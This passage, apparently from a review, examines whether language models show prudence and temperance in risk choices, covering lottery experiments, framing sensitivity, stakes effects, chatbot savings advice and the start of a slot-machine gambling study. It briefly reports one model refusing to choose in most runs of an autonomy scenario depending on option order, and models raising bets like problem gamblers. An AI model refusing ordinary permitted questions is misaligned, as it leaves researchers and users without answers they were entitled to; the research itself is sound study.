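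### Larger models and a test with skewed gambles

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, compared older models with newer ones and smaller models with larger ones. They asked twelve models from 2022 to 2024 a set of classic psychology questions, 100 times each. Six of the questions concerned preferences. An answer counted as rational if it followed expected utility theory, and as human-like if it departed from the theory the way most people do.

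Newer models gave human-like answers to the preference questions about 27 percentage points more often than older ones. For example, Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six questions, while the older Claude 2 did so for only one. Larger models gave human-like answers about 22 points more often than smaller ones, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Only one of the six questions clearly concerns skewed gambles. It is based on a pair of problems from Kahneman and Tversky (1979). Most people preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 to a sure gain of 5, but preferred a sure loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. The two gambles have the same variance and opposite skewness, so these choices could come from a strong liking for positive skewness or, as Kahneman and Tversky argued, from exaggerating small probabilities.

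The trend towards human-like answers on other preference questions did not extend to this one, which is the most relevant to prudence. None of the four large, newer models gave the human pattern in 100 attempts. GPT-4 gave the rational answers 92% of the time, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave answers that were neither rational nor human-like. This doesn't make the models imprudent, because a prudent person who is also risk averse may well refuse both gambles.

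Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback is partly responsible for the trend. They can't test this with their data, because developers had trained all twelve models with human feedback. The newer models also had more training data and different architectures. The trend may not have lasted, since the reasoning models of 2025 that Ge and colleagues tested mostly followed expected value.

### Four possible routes

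A model that chose the prudent lottery could have learned to do so in at least four ways. Research on other risk choices gives some support to each, and each predicts a different pattern of prudence and temperance.

**Imitation of human choices.** A model may have learned how people tend to choose from stories, advice and records of experiments. Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of prospect theory in the prompt and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes. Human-like answers to three of the questions instead rose by about 20 percentage points, and rational ones fell by about 29. This shows that describing a human pattern in a prompt can be enough to produce it, though text in training may not work in the same way.

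If models acquire human risk patterns mainly by imitating people, a base model should already favour the prudent lottery and reproduce the variety in people's choices, including those of the intemperate minority. A mixture of many people's attitudes would not follow one utility curve, so the base models' poor fit is compatible with imitation, but it is equally compatible with random answers.

A model could choose the prudent lottery by applying a utility function from an economics textbook, without having learned anything about how people choose. Models show little sign of doing this by default. Telling them to act as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by only about 4 points, and adding a four-step procedure with a concave utility function brought no clear further improvement.

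Researchers could use Noussair and colleagues' two extra choices to distinguish this route from imitation. Many of the Dutch students chose the prudent lottery but not the safer one, a combination that constant relative risk aversion rules out for risk-averse people. A model that often chose the same combination would be behaving more like people than like textbook theory.

Tuning on human ratings could make a model more cautious if raters prefer cautious answers. This is plausible because the ethics experiment shows that a small amount of tuning can change risk taking. Such tuning would probably teach the model to avoid bad outcomes in general. A model that learned only this could still pass the standard tests for prudence and temperance, as does a rule that considers only the worst outcome.

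A small change to the lotteries would show whether a model is choosing only by the worst outcome. Adding the same 1% chance of paying nothing to both lotteries in a pair cannot change which one is better under expected utility. But it gives both the same worst outcome, so a rule that compares only worst outcomes would no longer favour the prudent lottery. A developer could also test the effect of raters directly by training two copies of a model, one on ratings that favour caution and one on ratings that don't.

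**Learned calculation.** Reasoning models often choose the lottery with the higher average payoff, and mathematical training seems to strengthen this habit. Choosing this way would produce no prudence or temperance. One test is to add a small bonus to every payoff of the imprudent or intemperate lottery. An expected-value maximiser would switch to that lottery for a bonus of one cent, while a chooser with log utility would need about 3.1 in the worked prudence pair and 0.8 in the temperance pair.

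These routes can also combine, with a model learning the attitudes from text and later training strengthening or suppressing them. The best evidence would come from giving the same pairs of lotteries to every published stage of one model, such as Olmo. A steady preference for the prudent lottery in the base model could not have come from raters, but if the preference appeared only after training on raters' comparisons, it would be hard to attribute to text alone.

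## How wording, stakes and context move models' risk choices

A model's choice between two lotteries reveals a risk attitude only if the model would make the same choice when the question is worded differently. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, a detailed study published in November 2026 by researchers at the think tank Rethink Priorities, examined how steady models' risk choices are. It measured ordinary risk aversion, but the results also matter for prudence and temperance because they show how far irrelevant details can shift a choice. They also show how a model's caution changes as the payoffs grow, which is theoretically linked to prudence.

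### A gamble against a ladder of sure amounts

In the basic task, a model chooses between a gamble and a sure amount. The gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability, and the tokens have no stated value. The sure amount is a whole number of tokens from 5 to 15. The researchers asked about each amount 50 times, fitted a curve to the share of sure choices, and took the sure amount at which the curve crossed 50% as the certainty equivalent.

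An expected-value maximiser gambles when the sure amount is 9 or less and is indifferent at 10, where the sure amount equals the gamble's average. Most models take the sure amount in such a tie. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) gave nine models similar even-odds gambles, and most of the models gambled in only 11% to 38% of ties. A model that always takes the sure amount in a tie switches between 9 and 10, so its fitted certainty equivalent is about 9.5. The researchers therefore treat 9.5 as risk neutral.

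However, whole-token steps can hide mild risk aversion. Someone with utility $u(x) = x^{0.9}$, who is also prudent and temperate, values the gamble at 9.3 and makes the same eleven choices as an expected-value maximiser who prefers certainty in a tie. A score of 9.5 therefore rules out only strong risk attitudes.

### Which models change their answers

The researchers then changed features of the question that should not affect a real preference:

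- the order of the two options;
- the answer format (multiple choice, free text or a structured data format);
- whether the eleven sure amounts appeared together or in separate prompts;
- the wording, in 37 versions with the same content, such as legal jargon or the style of a detective novel;
- the surrounding information, in 31 versions, nearly all of which added a sentence, for instance that a poker group would see the answer or that it was Tuesday.

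The figure of 37 comes from the main text, but the variants listed in the appendix add up to 31. The table gives results for four current models, in tokens. The first row is the standard deviation over repeated runs, and the other rows are gaps between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents. For the two sets of text changes, the gaps exclude the most variable fifth.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
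|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Surrounding information | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Order | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Amounts together or separate | 1.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Answer format | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

Larger numbers mean less stability, so Opus 5 is the least stable of the four. The study's text describes it as "substantially more stable" than the others, but this contradicts the study's table and is presumably a mistake.

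Opus 5's shifts are modest for a study of risk aversion but large for a study of temperance. Changing the order of the options moves its certainty equivalent by about 10% of the gamble's standard deviation. In the worked pairs, a log-utility chooser's preference is worth about 12% of the standard deviation for prudence and under 3% for temperance. If order had as large an effect in those pairs, it could easily determine which option the model chooses in the temperance pair.

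The successor, Claude Opus 5.5, often refused to choose, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis. In one scenario about the model's own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. An experimenter who dropped refusals and used only one order could end up with hardly any data or a biased sample.

The other three models stayed steady, but none of the rewordings described the outcomes as losses, and loss wording had a large effect in earlier work. Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found that models with no further information chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. Most of those models were older, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language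 Models* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity outside lotteries. Across 82 models, the share voting for the same option was 4.3% under one description of a group vote and 68.8% under a logically equivalent one. A prudence test that calls its fixed amount a loss in one version and a missed gain in another could produce similar shifts.

### Why newer models are steadier

The researchers also tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-size ones, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and about 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The trend was less regular among the smaller models. The smallest GPT-5.4, for instance, was more risk averse (7.06) than its GPT-4 counterpart (8.97). By GPT-5.6, all sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

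Choices became steadier over the same generations. The researchers think both trends occurred because newer models increasingly calculate the average payoff and act on it, and this calculation gives the same answer however the question is phrased. Supporting this explanation, the older models came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt made the calculation easier, by showing all the sure amounts together or by asking for reasoning before the answer.

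The models' written reasoning fits this account. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families and used other language models to classify the answers. In six families, the newer model chose the option with the lower expected value less often. Newer models were also more likely to ignore the story around the numbers. Among the OpenAI models' answers that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it decides, but here the reasoning is consistent with the choices.

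Work by other groups supports the link between calculation and consistent choices. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, fitted simple rules to models' behaviour in some versions of a task, then used the rules to predict behaviour in reworded versions with the same payoffs. The tasks included a choice between lotteries. The rules often predicted less accurately after the rewording, but they carried over better for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, than for the other models.

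OpenAI's latest models have moved towards expected value, but this trend may not extend back through its earlier models. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 90 gambles to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and compared the models with 747 people. From GPT-4 onwards, each newer model gambled more often, and GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did. Fitted risk aversion did not differ significantly between the four models, but fitted loss aversion fell. The early increases in risk taking therefore may not have come from a straighter utility curve. They looked like movement towards human behaviour, as did the trend in Bini and colleagues' preference questions.

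### Steady choices without expected value

A model's choices can also stay steady under rewording if it follows a fixed rule other than maximizing expected value. In scenarios where the low outcome had a stated, drastic consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, models often took the safe option even when the gamble had the higher average payoff. Rewording these scenarios moved certainty equivalents by only 0.01 to 0.06, on a scale where 0 is the low payoff and 1 is the high payoff. When the low outcome was merely a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, the shifts were 0.15 to 0.24 among models that departed from expected value.

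The researchers tentatively suggest that a model chooses consistently whenever the scenario points to a single unambiguous rule, whether that rule is "never cross the threshold" or "take the higher average".

A model that minimises its chance of ending below some threshold can choose prudently or imprudently, depending on the threshold. In the prudence pair, the prudent lottery pays 60, 70 or 130 and the imprudent one pays 30, 90 or 100. With a threshold of 50, the model chooses the prudent lottery, which never falls short, over the imprudent one, which falls short a quarter of the time. Raising the threshold to 80 reverses the choice, because the prudent lottery then falls short three-quarters of the time and the imprudent one still a quarter. The same change reverses the choice in the temperance pair, where the temperate lottery's chance of falling short rises from 0 to 1/2 while the intemperate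 one's stays at 1/8.

Such a model would give the same answer to every rewording of one story but the opposite answer in another story. Stability under rewording is therefore necessary but not sufficient for measuring a higher-order attitude.

### Who benefits and what the payoffs are

Some models become more cautious when they choose for a person. The table shows six of the nine tested models' certainty equivalents for the same 20-token gamble, by recipient.

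| Model | The model itself | A person | Another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The remaining three models, like GPT-5.6 Sol, did not reliably distinguish between recipients.

When choosing for a person, the models had to estimate what that person would prefer. Kimi K3's 7.76 may therefore reflect a correct belief that people are risk averse, rather than any attitude of its own. A prudence test would have the same ambiguity, because a model might attach the risk to the better outcome when choosing for a user but be indifferent when choosing for itself.

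Giving the tokens a use also made models more cautious. The researchers told the models that the tokens would determine extra computing power, stronger steering towards helpful behaviour or, for a person, money at \$10 per token. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6 Sol again did not react.

The researchers next replaced the tokens with thirteen realistic scenarios, on subjects including medicine, farming, transport and an AI system's resources. Most models stayed close to expected value in most scenarios. Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly departed from expected value only in an investment decision, in which a teachers' pension fund could earn a fixed return or take an even chance of earning 12% or 2% a year for a decade.

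Caution in these scenarios isn't always risk aversion. In one sample answer, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without review over a gamble that averaged 45. It wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight catches its errors. A certainty equivalent measures risk aversion only if the chooser wants more of what is on offer, and Opus 5's explanation suggests that it did not.

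Some evidence suggests that models keep a recognisable attitude to risk across contexts. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) asked six models to steer a drone, prioritise patients and invest money. In each task, a model first rated the danger and then chose how boldly to act. Five of the six models kept the same order, from most to least cautious, in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The agreement is perfect only when Grok 4 is left out, which was done after seeing the results, and the ranking could stay the same even if every model became more cautious in some contexts. A ranking would also be of little use for studying prudence, which depends on which of two lotteries a given model prefers.

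### From rising stakes to prudence

The result with the closest connection to prudence comes from an experiment on the size of the payoffs. Each gamble paid half its average or one and a half times its average, with equal chances, and the averages ran from \$10 to \$10 million. The model compared the gamble with 41 sure amounts, and the prompt stated the expected value. These are the approximate risk premiums, as a share of the average payoff:

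| Model | At \$10 | At \$10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |

Two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutrality throughout.

Suppose that one utility function over the payoffs governs all of a model's choices. For a gamble with average $m$ and standard deviation $m/2$, the small-risk approximation gives a premium of

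$$\pi \approx \tfrac{1}{2}A\left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\pi}{m} \approx \frac{mA}{8},$$

where $A$ is absolute risk aversion. The product $mA$ is relative risk aversion. Premiums of 5% and 15% correspond to values of about 0.4 and 1.2, and solving exactly under constant relative risk aversion gives 0.38 and 1.12. Relative risk aversion thus roughly triples for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the payoffs grow a millionfold. Absolute risk aversion must then fall to about a 300,000th of its starting value. By the relation $A' = A(A-P)$ from the first section, a risk-averse chooser whose absolute risk aversion falls with the payoff has positive prudence $P$.

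This test is very easy to pass. A chooser with constant absolute risk aversion who gives up 50 cents on the \$10 gamble would value the \$10 million gamble at less than \$20 above its worst outcome of \$5 million, a premium of about 50% of the average. Any chooser who is slightly cautious at \$10 and whose premium at \$10 million is well below 50% therefore has lower absolute risk aversion at \$10 million than at \$10. A model that valued every gamble at 10% below its average would pass, even with no preference about where to place a risk.

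For GPT-5.6 Sol, even the direction of the inference is uncertain. If its premium at \$10 is exactly zero, its utility is linear there and concave at higher payoffs, so $u'''$ is negative somewhere in between, which is imprudent there. If the premium is as little as a millionth of a dollar, absolute risk aversion is again lower at \$10 million than at \$10. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because its sure amounts were 25 cents apart.

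It is also unclear why the premiums rise. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned the pattern from people or that safety training makes them more careful when more is at stake. The models' premiums rose with hypothetical payoffs, but *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) notes that in a well-known experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people became more risk averse when real payoffs grew but not when hypothetical ones did. In the Dutch panel, much larger hypothetical amounts did increase risk aversion but hardly changed the number of prudent choices.

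In other settings, models react to payoff size in ways that people don't. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying all of a game's payoffs by a constant changed how often five models cooperated, often in opposite directions. Much of the change occurred between amounts that people would consider equally trivial.

### Whether one utility function governs the choices

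The inference to prudence fails if different utility functions, or none, lie behind a model's choices at different stakes. The stakes experiment can't check this by itself because it used only one shape of gamble. A second experiment in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* varied the spread as well, for averages of \$4 to \$200 and with no story attached. Opus 5's certainty equivalents there can be converted into the coefficient $\gamma$ that a chooser with constant relative risk aversion would need:

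| Gamble (even odds) | Certainty equivalent, share of average | Implied $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| \$3.40 or \$4.60 | 98.0% | 1.7 |
| \$0 or \$8 | 90.4% | 0.13 |
| \$170 or \$230 | 98.9% | 1.0 |
| \$0 or \$400 | 82.6% | 0.22 |

The implied coefficient is more than ten times as large for the narrow \$4 gamble as for the wide one. As the stakes rise, it falls for narrow gambles and rises for wide ones. The steps between the sure amounts make the narrow-gamble figures imprecise, but the gap is still large after allowing for that. A utility curve that bent as sharply around every payoff as the narrow gambles suggest would make the wide gambles worth far less than Opus 5's choices imply.

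Gemini 3.8 Flash fails a similar check. A premium of at least 5% in the stakes experiment implies a coefficient of at least 0.38, and a chooser with that coefficient would value an even chance of \$0 or \$400 at no more than about \$132. In the second experiment, which used a different prompt, Gemini valued it at about \$190. The change in wording could explain the discrepancy, although Gemini's answers barely changed when the researchers reworded the token gamble.

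Even when a model explicitly uses a utility function, it may not apply it to the same quantity each time. In two sample answers about the pension fund, Opus 5 used constant relative risk aversion to choose between a sure 5% and the gamble. It took the sure return with a coefficient of about 5, but took the gamble with a coefficient of 10, which represents more caution. The first answer is right if the function applies to wealth after ten years, because the gamble is then worth a steady 3.7% a year. The second answer gave the gamble's value as 5.9%, which is right only for a single year's growth. Over ten years, the gamble would be worth 2.8% a year with that coefficient.

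Larger stakes can make choices less consistent with any utility function. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) scored models' risk choices on an index that equals 1 when a single utility function could explain all of them. Alibaba's Qwen scored 0.93 when the stakes were ten times their usual size, 0.90 at a hundred times and 0.80 at a thousand times.

The evidence therefore doesn't support the condition for Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, and their stakes results are at most weak evidence of prudence. A simpler explanation is that these models are more careful with large sums. That wouldn't lead them to favor either lottery in a prudence pair, because both involve sums of the same size.

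The researchers did not aim to measure higher-order attitudes, and every gamble they used had two equally likely outcomes and a sure alternative. Like the coin flips in Ouyang and colleagues' lottery task, these gambles differ only in average and spread. Schneider and Sutter did estimate prudence from such choices, but they linked the gambles so that each answer added a point to a single curve, and they assumed that one curve could account for all the answers. For models whose curve seems to change with the prompt and the spread, comparing lotteries that differ only in where the risk falls is safer. Even-odds gambles also leave out rare, extreme outcomes, which the researchers single out for future work because they matter most for safety.

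## Precautionary saving in the financial advice models give

Prudence should lead people to save more when their future income becomes riskier, and prudent people in the Dutch panel were more likely to have savings. Many people now ask chatbots how much to save, so the chatbots' answers are a natural place to look for prudence in language models. But a model can recommend saving for reasons unrelated to risk.

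### A saving problem with two periods

Suppose that someone earns 100 this year and 100 next year. Savings earn no interest, and the person cares equally about both years. If they save $s$, they spend $100-s$ this year and $100+s$ next year. The best amount makes an extra unit of spending equally valuable in both years. If next year's income also carries a zero-average risk $\varepsilon$, this means

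$$u'(100-s) = E\,u'(100+s+\varepsilon).$$

With no risk, a risk-averse person saves nothing, because spending is already equal. Now let next year's income be 150 or 50 with equal chances, so that the average is still 100. Under log utility, $u'(x) = 1/x$ and the condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{100-s} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{150+s}+\frac{1}{50+s}\right),$$

which gives $s = 11.2$. The person can't move the risk to another year, but saving makes them richer in the year when it arrives.

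Under quadratic utility, $u'$ is a straight line, so its average depends only on average spending and the person still saves nothing. The table adds other incomes and a third utility function, for a person who is risk averse but imprudent. Negative numbers mean borrowing.

| Next year's income | Log | Quadratic | Cubic, $u = x - cx^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 125 or 75 | 3.0 | 0 | −1.6 |
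| 150 or 50 | 11.2 | 0 | −6.3 |
| 90 for certain | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For small risks, the extra saving is about $\sigma^2P/4$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of income and $P$ is Kimball's measure of absolute prudence. Doubling the spread of income therefore roughly quadruples the extra saving.

In the last row, all three people save 5 because they expect to be poorer. A test of prudence must therefore make income riskier without changing its average. Patience can also look like prudence, because someone with log utility and a certain income of 100 in both years would save the same 11.2 if they valued next year's utility 25% more than this year's.

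### A lifetime of following a chatbot's advice

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, studied what would happen to people who followed a language model's advice every year. They asked 1,000 American adults to each write three prompts: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year and one asking how to invest. After quality checks, 952 sets remained. Most prompts were short, and only about a third of the descriptions included a dollar amount.

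The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22, using American data to generate random pay changes, job losses and investment returns. Each year, they assigned each simulated person a prompt written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, and changed the figures to match the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 answered the prompt in at most 200 words. A second model, GPT-5 Mini, turned the answer into dollar amounts for spending and saving, which determined the person's wealth at the start of the next year.

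The advice would change most people's finances considerably:

| | Respondents' own finances | Simulated people following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Less than \$10,000 in financial wealth | More than 20% of every age group | Almost nobody from age 30 |
| Own any equities | About two-thirds | Nearly everyone |
| Average share of wealth in equities | About 30% | About 65%, declining after age 45 |

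These numbers compare people's actual finances with what they would have after following the advice exactly for years. When the researchers applied one year's advice to the respondents' real circumstances, the average equity share rose by only about 5 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar advice, as did the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, added in a July revision.

The recommendations for larger savings buffers, wide ownership of equities and less exposure to them later in life agree with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should spread spending and risk over their lives. The details fit the theory less well. Multiples of 10% made up 31% of the recommended saving rates. More than 98% of recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of wealth, a well-known rule of thumb, but under the theory retirees should spend faster in nearly every case.

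Some of these departures came from the way people wrote their prompts. The researchers also tried an "academic" prompt, which listed the person's full circumstances, stated the expected returns and told the model to act as an adviser trained in life-cycle planning. This prompt produced advice with fewer round numbers and steadier spending over the person's lifetime.

### Why a savings buffer is weak evidence of prudence

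The buffers could come from a rule that doesn't depend on risk. Emergency funds and similar topics appeared in 84% of GPT-5.2's answers but in only 6% of the prompts. In one published example, a 26-year-old asks how to enjoy life more without sacrificing their \$24,380 in savings. The advice includes keeping three to six months of essential expenses in a safe account. This target depends on spending, so a civil servant and a freelancer with the same expenses would get the same range.

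Chatbots also recommend different buffers for the same risk. Quartz (2026) reports on a study by Swarn Chatterjee, Brenda Cude and Gianni Nicolini, who gave several chatbots the same household scenario. The recommended emergency savings ranged from \$19,500 to \$37,500. The highest figure is nearly twice the lowest, about the gap that would result if one chatbot used three months of expenses and another used six.

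A model would show prudence if it advised people to save more when their income became riskier but its average stayed the same. Choukhmane and colleagues did not test this. Their simulated people all face the same process for pay and job loss, and the academic prompt describes income risk only as "normal". GPT-5.2 also has no memory of earlier years, so unless the prompt mentions swings in pay, it gets much the same information about someone whose pay swings widely as about someone with steady pay who earns the same amount that year.

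The closest thing to a test compares prompts on different topics. Prompts that mentioned economic conditions, usually worries about inflation or recession, led to recommended saving rates about 4 percentage points higher. Choukhmane and colleagues say this is consistent with a stronger precautionary motive. But a recession also lowers expected income, and in the two-period problem that leads even someone with quadratic utility, who has no precautionary motive, to save more.

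GPT-5.2's advice after a job loss suggests that it does not treat a savings buffer as protection against income risk. When simulated income fell by about half, recommended spending fell by a similar proportion, even for people with plenty of accessible savings. In the life-cycle model, spending barely fell because people drew on their savings. The academic prompt led to a smaller and shorter drop, so GPT-5.2 can give advice closer to the theory when the question supplies the relevant facts. This still doesn't show that GPT-5.2 adjusts the size of the buffer it recommends to the level of risk.

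### Patience or prudence in the fitted preferences

The researchers also looked for the preferences that would make a person in their life-cycle model behave most like someone following the advice. They assumed constant relative risk aversion and estimated its coefficient $\gamma$ and a discount factor $\beta$, the weight on next year's utility relative to this year's.

| Model and prompts | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ |
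|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, people's own prompts | 1.034 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.2, academic prompt | 0.990 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, people's own prompts | 1.054 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, people's own prompts | 1.032 | 5.3 |

A positive $\gamma$ implies prudence here only because of the formula, as in the utility curves fitted to models' gambles. A $\beta$ above 1 means caring more about next year than about this year, which is unusual. The researchers suggest that the model may set high targets because people tend to fall short of them, or because people may want to leave an inheritance, though few prompts mentioned one.

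The high $\beta$ could also reflect strong prudence. Under this formula, relative prudence is always $\gamma+1$, and the recommended equity shares limit how large $\gamma$ can be. If the advice includes more precautionary saving than this limit allows, the estimation can account for the excess only by raising $\beta$. But a fixed rule such as "save 20% of income" could also raise $\beta$. The academic prompt reduced both $\beta$ and the use of round numbers, which suggests a fixed rule is the better explanation. However, the prompt also ruled out any wish to leave an inheritance, which could account for some of the drop in $\beta$.

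A small change to the prompts would separate these explanations. One version could state that next year's take-home pay will be \$50,000, and the other that it will be \$30,000 or \$70,000 with equal chances. If the figures were pre-tax, a progressive tax would make average take-home pay lower in the risky version. Patience or a fixed saving rate would lead to the same advice in both versions, while prudence would lead to advice to save more in the second.

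Some personal-finance guides recommend a larger emergency fund for people with irregular incomes, and a model that had learned only this advice would also pass the test. A third version with a smaller risk, such as \$40,000 or \$60,000, would help detect this. A model that used one savings level for steady incomes and another for irregular ones would recommend the same extra saving for both risks, whereas a log-utility chooser would set aside several times as much extra for the larger risk.

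The test would need many repetitions. When the researchers submitted the same prompt five times, the recommended annual spending had a median standard deviation of \$3,220. With that much variation, each version would need about 80 answers for a \$1,000 difference to be twice its standard error. The result would still describe advice to a user, which may not reflect the model's own attitude.

### Simulated households

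Economists have also had language models play households, which lets them control income directly. In *A Multi-LLM-Agent-Based Framework for Economic and Public Policy Analysis* (Hao and Xie, 2025), five models from 2024 solved a two-period saving problem. Each played a middle-aged worker in a Chinese city who had savings of about 142,000 units and an income of 958,000 before retirement and 244,000 afterwards. Both incomes were certain, so the experiment could not test prudence.

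The results do show that a high saving rate can be misleading. In one version, the models received no utility function and followed their "gut feeling". Most tended to leave some of their lifetime resources unspent, although they had no risk to guard against. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often did this even when the prompt supplied a utility function to maximise. When incomes are uncertain, the same pattern could easily be mistaken for precautionary saving.

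Hao and Xie's problem would test prudence if the retirement income were equally likely to be zero or twice the original amount. With their utility function ($\gamma = 2$), the best spending before retirement would then fall by about 5%, from about 726,000 units to 687,000. In the original problem, with the utility function given, only DeepSeek-V3 had an average error smaller than that (2%). The other four models' average errors ranged from 7% for GPT-4o to 31% for Llama 3.1 405B. Newer models would probably calculate better, but a test of their own prudence should leave out the utility function, since supplying one would mostly test their arithmetic.

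Larger simulations let many households interact in one economy. In *EconAgent* (2023), an early example, language models decided how much to work and consume. Over long runs, such simulations could hide a response to risk. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) describes how simulated people come to behave alike as the system repeatedly summarises their histories. If this happened to households with safe and risky incomes, their saving could converge for reasons unrelated to risk.

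No known simulation gives the same language-model households both safer and riskier incomes with the same average. The Krusell–Smith economy, a standard model in which households save partly because they may lose their jobs, is a promising setting for one. Choukhmane and colleagues cite work by Sergiy Verstyuk and Michael Douglas that places language models in such an economy. A researcher could raise the risk of unemployment there and increase wages just enough to keep average income constant.

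### Income risk and equity exposure

Temperance should affect where people put their savings. The pension-fund choice described earlier involved only one risk, but most workers who buy shares already face a risk to their pay. A temperate investor has a reason to hold fewer shares when the risk to their pay grows.

Suppose someone has 100 to divide between cash and a fund that gains 30% or loses 20% with equal probability. Under log utility, they put 83 in the fund. If they also face an independent income risk of plus or minus 40, they put in only 60. A quadratic investor would invest the same amount with or without the income risk.

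Temperance does not guarantee such a reduction. The income risk also makes a prudent person value extra money more, which adds to the appeal of the fund's positive average return. When both risks are small, a risk-averse and prudent investor reduces their holding only if

$$-\frac{u''''}{u'''} > -\frac{u''}{u'}.$$

Log utility satisfies this, since the left side is $3/x$ and the right side is $1/x$. A reduction would therefore be good evidence that such an investor is temperate, while no reduction could mean that their temperance was too weak.

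GPT-5.2 recommends lower equity shares to young workers, who have decades of uncertain pay ahead of them. This could reflect temperance, but the advice to build an emergency fund first would produce the same pattern. The 26-year-old in the published example began with 26% of their savings in equities and had 45% a year later, when the fund was largely in place. Constant relative risk aversion implies temperance, yet life-cycle models that assume it usually lead to high equity shares for the young, because future pay resembles a large holding of safe bonds unless it tends to fall when share prices do.

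Prompts that mentioned economic conditions lowered the recommended equity share by about 2 percentage points. This result is also ambiguous, because a recession can reduce share prices and pay together. Even an investor with quadratic utility would buy fewer shares if losses in shares and pay tended to coincide, or if expected returns had fallen. Testing for temperance would require an income risk unrelated to the stock market, such as uncertainty about whether a particular employer will renew a contract.

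Mentioning gender in a prompt raises a similar problem. Adding "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" to otherwise identical prompts lowered the recommended share in diversified equity funds by about half a percentage point. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may be using gender as a proxy for risk preferences or labour-market risk, or may be repeating a stereotype. Only a response to labour-market risk would be relevant to temperance, and the experiment can't distinguish between the three explanations.

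A test would also have to account for the model's tendency to leave existing investments alone. In the simulated lifetimes, GPT-5.2 mostly advised people on where to put new savings, so recommended equity shares changed almost one for one with market returns. The recommended share for someone with large existing holdings might therefore barely change, even if greater income risk made the model's advice about new investments more cautious. Asking how to invest a first lump sum would avoid this.

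In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each chose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for the same 1,000 invented investors. A researcher could adapt this design to test temperance by creating pairs of investors who differ only in the spread of their future income, with the same average and no link to share prices. The models should name an exact percentage to hold in shares, because a choice among three portfolios would be too coarse to reveal a small shift.

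## Risk taking when models act over many steps

Language models can give a single answer, such as advice about someone else's savings, but they also carry out tasks with many steps, in which they spend budgets or place bets whose results change what they can do next. A model's stated attitude to risk, shown in self-descriptions and answers to hypothetical questions, may differ from its enacted attitude, shown in these tasks. Experiments have measured how much risk models take when they act and how much this depends on the freedom they have, but not whether they act prudently or temperately.

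### A slot machine that loses money

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), Lee, Shin and colleagues had six models play a simulated slot machine. "Addiction" here refers to behaviour that clinicians associate with problem gambling, such as raising bets to win back losses, and doesn't imply craving. The model started each game with \$100. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so the model lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet. Before each round, it could stop and keep its money.

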